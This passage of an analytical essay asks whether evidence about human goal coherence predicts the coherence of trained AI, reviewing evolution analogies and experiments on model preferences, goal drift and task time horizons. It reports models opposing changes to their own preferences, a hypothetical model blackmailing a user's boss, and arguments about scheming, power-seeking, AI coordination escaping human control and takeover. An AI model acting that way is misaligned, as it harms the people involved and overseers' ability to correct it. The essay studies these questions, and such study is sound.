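In *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2010), Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson apply this idea to self-control. They think people keep to their plans much more by arranging their surroundings and relying on others than by inner effort. A calendar fixes the time for a task, a routine removes the need to decide again each morning, and a running partner makes it embarrassing to stay in bed. This fits the finding that people with good self-control spend less effort resisting temptation. The patient who couldn't begin mowing until his son told him to move is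 an extreme example of relying on someone else to get started.

These supports can fail. People can ignore reminders or keep following routines that no longer serve a purpose. Friends may encourage drinking as easily as running. Someone who retires or moves to a new city can lose most of these supports at once.

Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind is partly a question of definition, but anyone measuring coherence has to decide which supports to leave in place during the test. A doctoral student might look single-minded with her supervisor and calendar but aimless without them. These supports don't determine what she wants, though, since the same calendar would help her if she decided to quit and open a bakery.

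### Know-how that nobody designed

Some supports are traditions much older than the people who use them. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two days before baking them. Just boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who took this shortcut would probably think she had saved herself work, but the remaining cyanide does damage over years. After Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without these methods, chronic poisoning became a lasting problem in some places.

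According to Henrich, such methods develop because people copy successful members of their community, including steps whose purpose they can't see. Communities that happen upon a better version do better, and others copy them. A cook who spends days preventing an illness that would take years to appear may only be doing what her mother did, much as an animal can follow an evolved drive without knowing what it is for. An observer might mistake this for great foresight.

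Copying also preserves harmful customs, such as the binding of girls' feet in China. It explains old practices better than new projects, which somebody has to plan.

### Groups that contradict themselves

Putting people together can also destroy coherence. Suppose a council of three has money for one building, and each councillor has a consistent ranking:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
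|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Library | Pool | Sports hall |
| Ben | Pool | Sports hall | Library |
| Carla | Sports hall | Library | Pool |

Majorities on the council prefer the library to the pool, the pool to the sports hall, and the sports hall to the library. This is a preference cycle, like the one in a group of worms with different preferences. The French mathematician Condorcet described the problem in 1785.

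The council could lose money in the same way as the academic with her three contracts. If it has already chosen the sports hall, a majority will vote to switch to the pool, then to the library, and then back to the sports hall, and the council will pay an architect each time. A rule against reopening decisions would prevent this, but it would give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the first vote is between the library and the pool, the library wins and then loses to the sports hall. If the first vote is between the pool and the sports hall, the library is the final winner, and if it is between the sports hall and the library, the pool is.

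Cycles can be uncommon. If each councillor is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%.

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts and reasons. The philosophers Christian List (not the economist John List) and Philip Pettit discuss a court of three judges. A defendant is legally liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

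| Judge | Valid contract? | Defendant broke it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule can't entirely solve this. No rule can accept every consistent combination of individual views, treat all members alike, decide each question by the same method using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

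The court can still avoid contradiction by giving up one of these conditions. If it votes only on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it will find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Pettit argues that to stay consistent, a group must sometimes accept a view that most of its members reject. The consistency comes from the group's procedures, and an observer couldn't have predicted the verdict by asking each judge whether the defendant was liable.

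### Whose coherence a decades-long project shows

Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, stopped in the sixteenth century and finished in 1880, partly by following surviving medieval drawings. The drawings and the half-built church preserved the goal for longer than any one person could have held it, until people wanted to take it up again.

The mathematician Andrew Wiles had much less outside direction. He first wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at age ten, and as an adult he worked on it for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret, before announcing a proof in 1993. A university paid his salary and other mathematicians had developed many of the methods he needed, but no institution gave him the goal or checked his progress. His case is good evidence that one person can hold a difficult goal for years, but not that many people can.

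Most long projects fall between these two. The medical student chose her own career, but her school sets the exam dates, her parents ask about her results, and she would lose years of fees by leaving. If she qualifies, that shows a person with these supports can keep a goal for fifteen years. It is much weaker evidence that her own preferences stayed constant, since without the supports she might have given up on many evenings.

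But these supports explain only part of people's consistency, because people invented calendars and pension plans, and someone has to decide to use them. The Philippine bank's clients had to recognize a problem and choose a remedy before the lock could help them. A student who picks a demanding supervisor because she knows she drifts is using her intelligence to make up for her inconsistency.

People supported by institutions, tools and rules are the right ones to study when judging what people can do to the world, because people nearly always have such supports. To test whether intelligence brings coherence by itself, researchers would need to follow people who lost their supports for reasons unrelated to their ambitions, such as a college closing, and compare them with similar people who kept theirs. It is also hard to separate an AI model's own coherence from the help it gets from software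 that stores its plans and reminds it of the task.

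## Whether the evidence carries over to trained AI

People's goals come from natural selection, upbringing and the institutions around them, while an AI model's behaviour comes mostly from a training process that developers design. A fact about people is therefore evidence about AI only if its cause is also present in AI, or if something else would have the same effect. Four inferences from people to AI are common, and each needs a premise that connects the two:

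| Premise about people | Premise connecting people to AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The most intelligent animal is inconsistent | Its inconsistency comes from its intelligence | Highly intelligent AI will be inconsistent |
| Some people pursue worldwide, century-long aims, though selection never favoured their ancestors for having them | Goals that AI learns in training can grow in the same way | AI trained on small tasks may acquire very large goals |
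| People dominate other species despite being inconsistent | AI could gain a similar advantage over people | Inconsistency in AI would do little to protect people |
| Finishing long work takes coherence as well as intelligence | Developers select AI for finished work | Training will make AI more coherent as it makes it more intelligent |

### Whether inconsistency comes from intelligence

We can't tell from one species which of its traits come from its intelligence and which come from its history. For example, people are the only animals that cook, but nobody expects AI to cook because it is intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein tried to find more cases by having judges rank 60 entities, but the judges may have mistaken simple behaviour for coherence.

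Ngo thinks that people's inner conflicts may be only an accident of how they evolved, although an AI could also develop separate parts that work against each other. Conflicts in AI may be easier to repair, since developers can retrain a model more directly than anyone can retrain a brain. But noticing a conflict doesn't guarantee a successful repair. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace suspects that most repairs would work better than this, but she doesn't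 know.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason why flexible intelligence might need competing values. No mind can consider everything it could do. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could follow about 4 × 10^88 sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. A mind therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant before it calculates.

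Heylighen says evolved values guide animals' behavior. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it does harm. Different values respond to different situations, and they often conflict. An animal approaching food may run away when a twig cracks, because fear overrides hunger. Heylighen thinks an agent with a single overriding goal would lack this flexibility. He also thinks language models have absorbed many competing human values by learning to predict human writing. He expects that a model asked to maximize paperclip production would not suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

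Chess programs are a good counterexample to part of this argument. They have one goal and can't search every sequence of moves, yet they beat the best human players by concentrating on promising ones. Heylighen points out that such shortcuts usually work only for one kind of problem. But a more general system could learn many shortcuts and use them all for the same goal.

An agent can have many values and still choose consistently. A person who cares about many things can pass a GARP test, and an animal that stops eating when it hears a predator has not contradicted itself. Heylighen's argument is therefore better evidence that intelligent AI will have many values than that it will choose inconsistently. Human values also don't reliably rule out harmful steps. Heylighen himself says that a model trying to save a user's job might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies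 on further training to prevent this.

### How small goals could become large ones

Our ancestors lived in small groups, and selection never favoured those who cared about faraway places or the distant future. Yet some people now spend their lives trying to influence the whole world, and a few hope to affect it for centuries. Ngo infers that AI might acquire equally large goals even if developers train it only on small, short tasks.

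Ngo's explanation is that a mind's goals consist of concepts, which can apply to new situations. A child who learns to hate cruelty in her school can later hate it in a country she has never visited. Similarly, an AI that is always rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might learn the goal of gathering as many resources as possible, and then apply it to the real world. Ngo also expects developers to encourage longer-term goals, since an AI that runs a company has to consider effects years away.

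Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, weakens this argument by pointing out that each person is a new learner who grows up in the modern world, not someone who learned their goals in the ancestral environment and then carried them into this one. A woman who campaigns about the climate of 2100 probably heard about it at school, so her concern isn't a small ancestral goal that grew when circumstances changed.

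But her childhood supports a version of Ngo's argument. The rewards that shaped her were mostly immediate, such as food, praise and company, yet they led her to care about people not yet born. An AI model could likewise receive all its rewards for short tasks while learning about century-long projects from what it reads. The human case shows that long-term concerns can develop this way, but not that they are likely to, since most people still care mainly about their own families and work.

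Ngo points out that nobody had to plan humanity's conquest of the planet over centuries, so it doesn't show that large goals are common either. He also doubts that intelligence alone produces agency, since a language model might one day answer questions that no human can and still have no goals of its own.

Whether an AI would seek power depends partly on how far ahead its goals extend. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that gaining power takes effort now and brings benefits later, so it is useful only to an agent that cares about the world weeks, months or years from now. An AI that cared only about giving a good answer to the current question would have much less reason to seek power.

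### Whether inconsistency would protect people

The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Sohl-Dickstein with a parody in which an amoeba reassures other amoebas about humans. The amoeba says that amoebas are the smartest creatures it knows of, and that they are a mess. Its research suggests that smarter creatures are even less coherent, so it concludes that humans are unlikely to pursue any goal well enough to threaten amoebas. But people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, which requires only that they want a clean sink, not that they have a lifelong plan to exterminate amoebas.

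Gwern argues that a large difference in power can outweigh a difference in coherence. The United States Congress came near the bottom of Sohl-Dickstein's coherence ranking, but it still makes laws that people have to obey. Incoherence would protect us only if it grew fast enough with intelligence to cancel out the extra power, and nobody has measured whether it does. We also tend to judge something's power by what it gets done, so our estimates of its power may already account for its incoherence.

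One reply is that people became dominant together, not as individuals. Even the person with the bleach depends on a chemical industry. Pope roughly estimates the effect of passing on what people learn. If a brain changes what it has learned twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In most species, almost all of that learning disappears when the animal dies. If human culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of it, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why people could transform the planet without much change in their brains.

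Inconsistent individual humans dominated other species with the help of language, inherited knowledge and institutions, which also made them more consistent. It doesn't follow that a single inconsistent AI could do the same, but AI systems could work in groups too. Byrnes argues that if billions of people could develop language, science and a $100 trillion economy from scratch, so could billions of AIs that learned the way brains do. He doesn't think billions of current language models could, partly because they can't develop language without training data that already contains it.

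Gwern's parody also leaves out resistance. Amoebas can't notice a threat and organize against it, but people can switch off computers and change how they train the next model. An AI that kept abandoning its plans would have more trouble with people than people have with amoebas. So incoherence in AI may offer people some protection while the two have similar power, and less as AI becomes more powerful. An AI as coherent as an ordinary person might still be dangerous, particularly if people had already given it a lot of power.

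### What developers select for

Intelligence and persistence are nearly unrelated in people, but developers could make them increase together in AI by selecting for work that needs both. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a model fails if it loses track of the aim at any of them. A model that stays on track 95% of the time at each step will finish about 36% of such jobs. A model that stays on track 99% of the time will finish about 82%, even if the two are equally good at solving the steps. Training that rewards finished jobs would therefore favour whatever keeps a model on track.

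Selecting for a combination of two traits can raise both without making them positively correlated, as at the imaginary college where the most able students had less drive than the rest. Similarly, the most intelligent of the models that developers choose to release may not be the most persistent.

How coherent a useful AI needs to be is a separate question. Grace describes a range that starts with an ordinary thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system far along the range, close to a utility maximizer, would take every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including funding research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. No physical system can fully be a utility maximizer, because the calculations are too large, so Grace calls everything that falls short, including people, a pseudo-agent.

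Near the weak end of the range, she imagines a robot that follows a huge number of "if this, then that" rules. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make it tidier. It would also have no tendency to become more coherent, since none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself.

Grace doubts that customers will want the strongest agents, because an agent that relentlessly pursues slightly wrong instructions may do a lot of damage. As minor evidence, she says employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. She expects demand to settle on agents that do most of what users want without too many side effects. She thinks these agents will probably still be stronger than is best for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the users.

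Byrnes sees stronger pressure the other way, toward AI that has preferences about the future. An AI without them would be safer, he says, but would get little done, and a less careful company would soon overtake the one that built it. Both arguments are plausible, and they don't completely conflict, because an AI can care about the results of its work without caring about one result above everything else.

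Competition could also shape AI in ways that no developer intends. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, argues that natural selection would act on a population of competing AIs. Selection requires only that AIs differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some differences affect which AIs spread. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs even if nothing goes wrong in training.

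Heylighen thinks selection so far has favoured AI that pleases its users, and that the danger is flattery rather than dominance. *The Selfish Machine* illustrates the same disagreement with intelligent aliens. If they had evolved by natural selection, they might well be selfish and hungry for power, but optimists say the same reasoning doesn't apply to AI. The outcome depends on who does the selecting. Breeders have made dogs obedient by choosing which ones reproduce, and developers can do something similar as long as they control which models people copy and use.

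The inference from selection for finished work seems the most convincing of the four, because developers have a clear reason to select for it. But it mainly predicts persistence at whatever task a user assigns. A model might work with great determination to fix software for one customer in the morning and plan a wedding for another in the afternoon, but that would not give it a goal of its own that lasts from one job to the next.

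### Natural selection or learning within a life

Natural selection gave people the drives they share, such as hunger and a wish for status, and learning turns those drives into individual goals, such as becoming a surgeon. What can be inferred about AI from humans therefore depends partly on whether training is more like natural selection or more like learning.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared training to natural selection. Both processes repeatedly change a system so that it does better by some measure, and both might produce a mind that looks for ways to achieve a different goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI will not end up with the goals its developers train it for, just as people did not end up with the goal of reproducing.

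*The Evolution Argument Sucks* breaks the argument into steps: natural selection resembles a loss function (the formula that measures a model's errors in training), people don't try to minimize the loss that selection measured, and so AI won't try to minimize its loss either. The essay objects that evolution has no goals for people to depart from. The argument can avoid this objection by referring only to what selection favoured. But one example shows only that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else, not that it always does.

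In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes distinguishes two algorithms involved in training an AI to play Pac-Man. The inner one chooses moves based on the screen, and the outer one edits the inner one to improve its play. Natural selection edited the brain's algorithm in a similar way. But the brain it produced still had to learn almost everything, whereas the edited Pac-Man algorithm can already play. Byrnes therefore prefers to compare natural selection to the programmers, who design the learning process and its rewards, and training to a person's learning after birth.

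In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith suggests that evolution would be a closer comparison to AI training if it selected directly among adult brains that already understood ideas such as genetic fitness, rather than among genes that build brains. Some of the obstacles that Cosmides and Tooby described would then be much smaller. Early humans could not see how many grandchildren a meal would lead to, but a developer can check within minutes whether a model's program works. The model may also have read a description of what its developers want. Training might therefore teach a model to pursue what it rewards more directly than selection could teach people to pursue reproduction.

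Alex Turner and Pope recommend studying how people acquire values during their lives. A mother's genes contain no description of her daughter, yet she comes to love that particular child. Some process must have turned general rewards into a specific attachment, and researchers could look for it and try to use it in AI. The same process could work in systems far more capable than people, just as the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that lift far more than any bird can. Even so, Pope says that learning within a lifetime is only somewhat informative about AI, and that being more informative than evolution is a low bar.

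Selection and learning are also hard to separate completely. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes theories in which a developing brain produces many connections and keeps the useful ones, much as selection keeps useful genes. It suggests that training a large neural network can look similar, because the network begins with many random settings and training strengthens some of them. Classifying training as "selection" or "learning" is therefore less informative than asking what it changes, how quickly it gets feedback, and how much it preserves.

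Language models also learn in a way that neither comparison captures. Byrnes points out that most of their abilities come from predicting text that people wrote. A child may copy her father's cooking because she wants to please him or wants something to eat, but a language model learns to continue a recipe whether or not it wants anything. If Byrnes is right, a model could learn someone else's pattern of behaviour this way without the drives that originally caused it. Developers then often train the model further with rewards, which looks more like how people learn from success and failure.

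### Which causes of human inconsistency training shares

Current language models don't get hungry, frightened or lonely. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, says that drives such as curiosity and self-preservation underlie an animal's agency, and that passive models lack them. Without these drives, a model has fewer urges that could conflict, but also less reason to start anything. Heylighen says that a model does nothing between prompts and would not try to restore its own electricity supply. In this respect it is a little like the patients who sat still until someone spoke to them, though for a completely different reason.

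Training can introduce other conflicts. People with incompatible values wrote the text that models learn from, and Heylighen notes that a model's answers to different prompts can seem to express different values. Developers may also reward a model both for being helpful and for refusing harmful requests, and these aims conflict when a request is both useful and risky. So we should expect fewer conflicts between basic urges in AI than in humans, but perhaps more contradictions between conversations. Minai thinks any AI able to act independently in the real world would need drives of its own. If he is right, AI could have some of the same conflicts as humans.

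Discounting works differently in AI because programmers can choose the formula. Reinforcement learning usually uses exponential discounting, which favours consistent preferences over time because it doesn't cause reversals. It may also favour short-term goals. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. But a trained model's choices won't necessarily follow the formula, especially if it first learned to imitate people. Noisy forecasts could also cause preference reversals in a model, as they can in people.

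AI models have no close counterpart to tiredness. A model doesn't need sleep, and in most current systems its weights stay fixed while it works. This should help it persist at dull tasks. But as the record of a long task grows, the model may start to overlook instructions near the beginning. Unlike a person, it may also not get bored with a method that isn't working. It would then do well on a simple test of persistence while wasting a lot of time.

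People need working frontal lobes to keep a goal in mind, and some patients with frontal lobe damage ignore a rule they can still recite. A language model's attention mechanism gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for what comes next, so an instruction can keep influencing the answer. This may be enough for a conversation. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), it is unresolved whether AI can reason over long periods in a way that goes beyond handling longer texts. An AI that kept learning on the job could also change its goals, and Minai warns that experience might gradually erase the good behaviour it started with. It is therefore unclear whether AI will be better or worse than people at keeping a goal for years.

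Outside support clearly has a counterpart in trained AI. Software can store a model's plan, prompt it with the next step and check its work, and a person can correct its mistakes. Byrnes compares current AI to a world in which people could do parts of the work of running a company but needed angels to assign the tasks and coordinate the project. In reality, people and their institutions can run companies without such help, and he expects that future AI systems won't need human help either.

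Such support makes AI more coherent in practice, and developers can design it for that purpose, whereas many human traditions developed by accident. It also gives people some control, since they can change the stored plan or stop sending reminders. If AIs begin to support each other, people could lose that control. Ngo points out that the coherence of a group of AIs would depend partly on its training. Members that had learned to cooperate could form a coherent group even if none was very coherent alone, while members that had learned to compete might work against each other.

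### One evolutionary history and one highly intelligent species

Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can study, so even a perfect understanding of people would give us one example. Our language, skilled hands, long childhoods, strong social drives and large brains evolved together, so we can't remove one and see whether the others still lead to large goals. Comparisons with other animals help only a little, because the animals are much less intelligent and share many of our drives. Birds are the most useful comparison, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago and some of them became clever independently, but we can't learn much about a mind that can plan for decades from a raven that plans for the next day.

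The human evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Only a species with language and a good deal of technology could write about how intelligence relates to goals. If other intelligent species had been too disorganized to build anything, or had destroyed themselves, we might never hear about them. Humans may therefore be unusually successful examples of intelligent life.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) questions whether even the human record can be called a success yet. The lineages that have survived longest lack general intelligence, mass extinctions have not spared the cleverest species, and human intelligence has created new ways for humanity to destroy itself. This is a good reason not to treat a short period of human dominance as the normal result of intelligence. It isn't evidence that intelligence makes goals less coherent, since a species could destroy itself by pursuing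 a goal coherently.

Minai draws the opposite lesson from the shortage of examples. Animals, and especially people, are the only existing cases of general intelligence, so he thinks we should base our expectations of AI on them. That is reasonable when there is nothing better to go on. But he defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, which already includes some kind of self-interest. If intelligence means only what IQ tests estimate, it is still an open question whether an intelligent system needs goals of its own.

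Language models provide partly independent evidence. They can solve difficult problems without having evolved to find food, raise children or compete for status, but they learned from human writing. Researchers can also train versions of a model that differ in only one respect, such as their data or rewards, and give them identical choices, which they can't do with human evolution.

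## Tests of coherence on AI models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, reword it, and compare the answers with those of larger or smaller models. They still have to test consistent choice, constancy and persistence separately. Lassiter and Bent (2026) similarly treat goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time as different dimensions of an AI agent in *Defining AI Agents*.

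### Whether one ranking explains a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, including GPT-4o, on 500 short descriptions of possible facts about the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed the model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer.

The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, to allow for some randomness. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The utilities explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Preference cycles were also rarer in larger models. In the largest, they appeared in fewer than 1% of the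 sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if every answer were random.

This resembles how children become more consistent between the ages of 7 and 11. It differs from the results for adults, among whom intelligence makes little difference to consistency. But the models probably differed much more in ability than the adults did, so the comparison with children is fairer.

The method may also make models look more consistent than they are. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the option listed first would therefore seem indifferent between the two, although its answers contradicted each other.

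*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. The models chose between religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each subject predicted an average of 94% of the choices held back for testing.

But the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, because outcomes the models preferred did not work as incentives. When Mazeika and colleagues had asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time, a looser connection than their other results might suggest. People show a similar gap when they sincerely intend to exercise and then don't.

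### Contradictions that are not random

When a ranking predicts 94% of a model's choices, Mazeika's method treats the other 6% as random deviations from one true ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests and rejects this assumption.

One of its tests applies a strict rule to repeated choices. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, since A and C are further apart in its preferences than either of the other pairs. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time breaks this rule, though it would pass the looser test that Yu and colleagues gave people with frontal lobe damage, which requires only 50%.

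The model gpt-oss-20b broke the strict rule when it judged moral dilemmas, with violations concentrated in particular groups of items. No single ranking fit all of the models' choices, even when the researchers kept the instructions and the order of options fixed. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one.

This is somewhat like the council whose members were each consistent but whose majority votes formed a cycle. A model trained on millions of people's writing could plausibly have learned several of their rankings. The result doesn't contradict the 94% figure, because a model can follow one ranking most of the time and another in a small set of cases.

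### When the wording or the task changes

People's choices can depend on whether a doctor describes a treatment by how many patients it saves or by how many die. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this kind of test to language models, comparing the principle a model states with the choices it makes when the wording or the situation changes. Such results are hard to generalize. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of tests of whether models choose like consistent consumers vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

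Models can also be inconsistent when asked to put dollar values on things. If a model judges that a better seat on a flight is worth $30 to a traveller, and that adding a free meal is worth another $20, it should value the two together at $50. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concludes that no single stable set of dollar values could produce a model's average answers. The models were estimating a person's preferences from that person's own description, so the contradictions may come from poor estimates and not be evidence about the models' own goals.

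According to the survey, researchers run a GARP test on a language model by treating the prompt as the budget and the text the model writes as the basket it buys. Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models behaved rationally when dividing small budgets, but those experiments covered only a handful of situations. Nobody has yet run GARP tests directly on models trained with some of the newer alignment methods, according to the survey.

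*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a new way to measure how closely a model follows the axioms, using the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. The paper stresses that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that it will follow them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing a model during training whenever its choices violate GARP. If developers did this, a good score on GARP tests would mean much less, as it did for the economists who recognized the snack test.

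### Keeping an assigned goal

Most tests of constancy give a model a goal and then pressure the model to drop it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies the model invested in. Over the following simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

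The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run under pressure with a run without it. A model that put 80% of its budget into the right companies without pressure and 60% with it had a drift of 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all four drifted to some degree. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions. Drift fell substantially when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal. With those instructions, the best system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

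In another version, the model had to pursue profits for a while as a means of reducing emissions later. The longer it did so, the worse it was at switching back to reducing emissions. Similarly, a person who starts saving to buy a house may years later care mainly about the savings. But people learn to value money because it keeps bringing them things they enjoy. The models received no rewards during the test, and the researchers found evidence that they were increasingly copying the pattern of their own earlier actions.

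Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same simulation. Under ordinary pressure, all five showed almost no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted from its assigned goal, and handed its record to a newer model. Many of the newer models continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version, which combined a handover with a change of goal.

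In that version, most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money to match it, but failed to sell the old, unsuitable shares. This looks like the goal neglect that Duncan found in people who could state a rule they weren't following. The resemblance may be superficial, since some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini, for example, sometimes kept the old shares until the researchers told it explicitly that its budget included them.

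Constancy is hard to define for a model, as one experiment shows. Halfway through, the researchers changed the goal in the opening instructions from profits to emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting. The researchers counted keeping the old goal as a failure, but a person who did so after her employer quietly edited her job description might seem admirably constant. These experiments measure how reliably a model follows the goal in its current instructions, which it could do perfectly without having a lasting goal of its own.

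### Human-looking impatience

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing whether preferences reverse as a reward draws near, which the experiments on goal drift don't test. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve much better than an exponential one. Among the models whose answers were orderly enough to analyse, larger models fitted the hyperbolic curve better.

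If we take this at face value, larger models discount the future in a more human way. But as Halevy showed with his students, a hyperbolic pattern in answers given on one day doesn't mean someone will abandon their plans later. Money is an even worse test for a model than for a person, because the model will never spend it. The model may simply have learned how people answer such questions.

The same researchers asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more opposed to large reversals. We would expect this of an agent that protects its goals, but the models only rated descriptions and had no opportunity to resist a change.

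### Finding the way to a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard describe an approach by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a model can do, then how fully it uses those abilities on a task. The aim is to avoid mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of interest. This resembles comparing the ambition of equally able people.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model as well as at its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, the same model that broke the strict rule about moral choices, to solve mazes drawn in text, moving one square at a time with the whole maze visible. It made more wrong moves in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The model was therefore responding to the problem itself and not to incidental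 features of the drawing.

In mazes where the model had to collect a key to open a door that blocked its path, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest route, 75% went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time.

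Lind's simulated ravens chose objects similarly, because the objects had acquired value by leading to food. The model may have learned from human writing that keys are usually worth having. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food that has become disgusting does better, because it no longer acts on the food's old value. Still, the model ignored the useless key in most runs, so the key sometimes distracted it but did not replace its goal.

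The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, with approximate positions for the model and its goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map, so some of its wrong moves may have been reasonable attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map. After the model reasoned in text, its activity contained less about the layout and later moves and more about the next move.

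This is better evidence of goal-directed action than the model's success rate alone, but it covers one fairly small model in a simple setting. It also provides little evidence about persistence, because the researchers ended each ordinary maze run once the model had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. They mention that models, including more advanced ones, often retrace their steps uselessly when they can see only part of a maze.

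### How long a task AI models can finish

The best-known measure of how AI models perform on long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Menon and colleagues cite METR's 2025 estimate that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

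METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks.

A 16-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of finishing a task that would take a person 16 hours. The model may finish much faster than the person, and it may be dependable only on much shorter tasks. If it were equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of a task, it would have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 5 hours and a 99% chance of finishing one of about 14 minutes.

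The time horizon also combines persistence with skill. A model may fail because it lost track of its aim or because it couldn't solve one of the steps. A model that became better at every step but no more persistent would still have a longer horizon, so the growing horizons don't establish that intelligence and persistence, which are nearly unrelated in people, rise together in AI. They do show that models can now finish assigned tasks far longer than any the apes and ravens were given.

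### Whether AI errors are consistent

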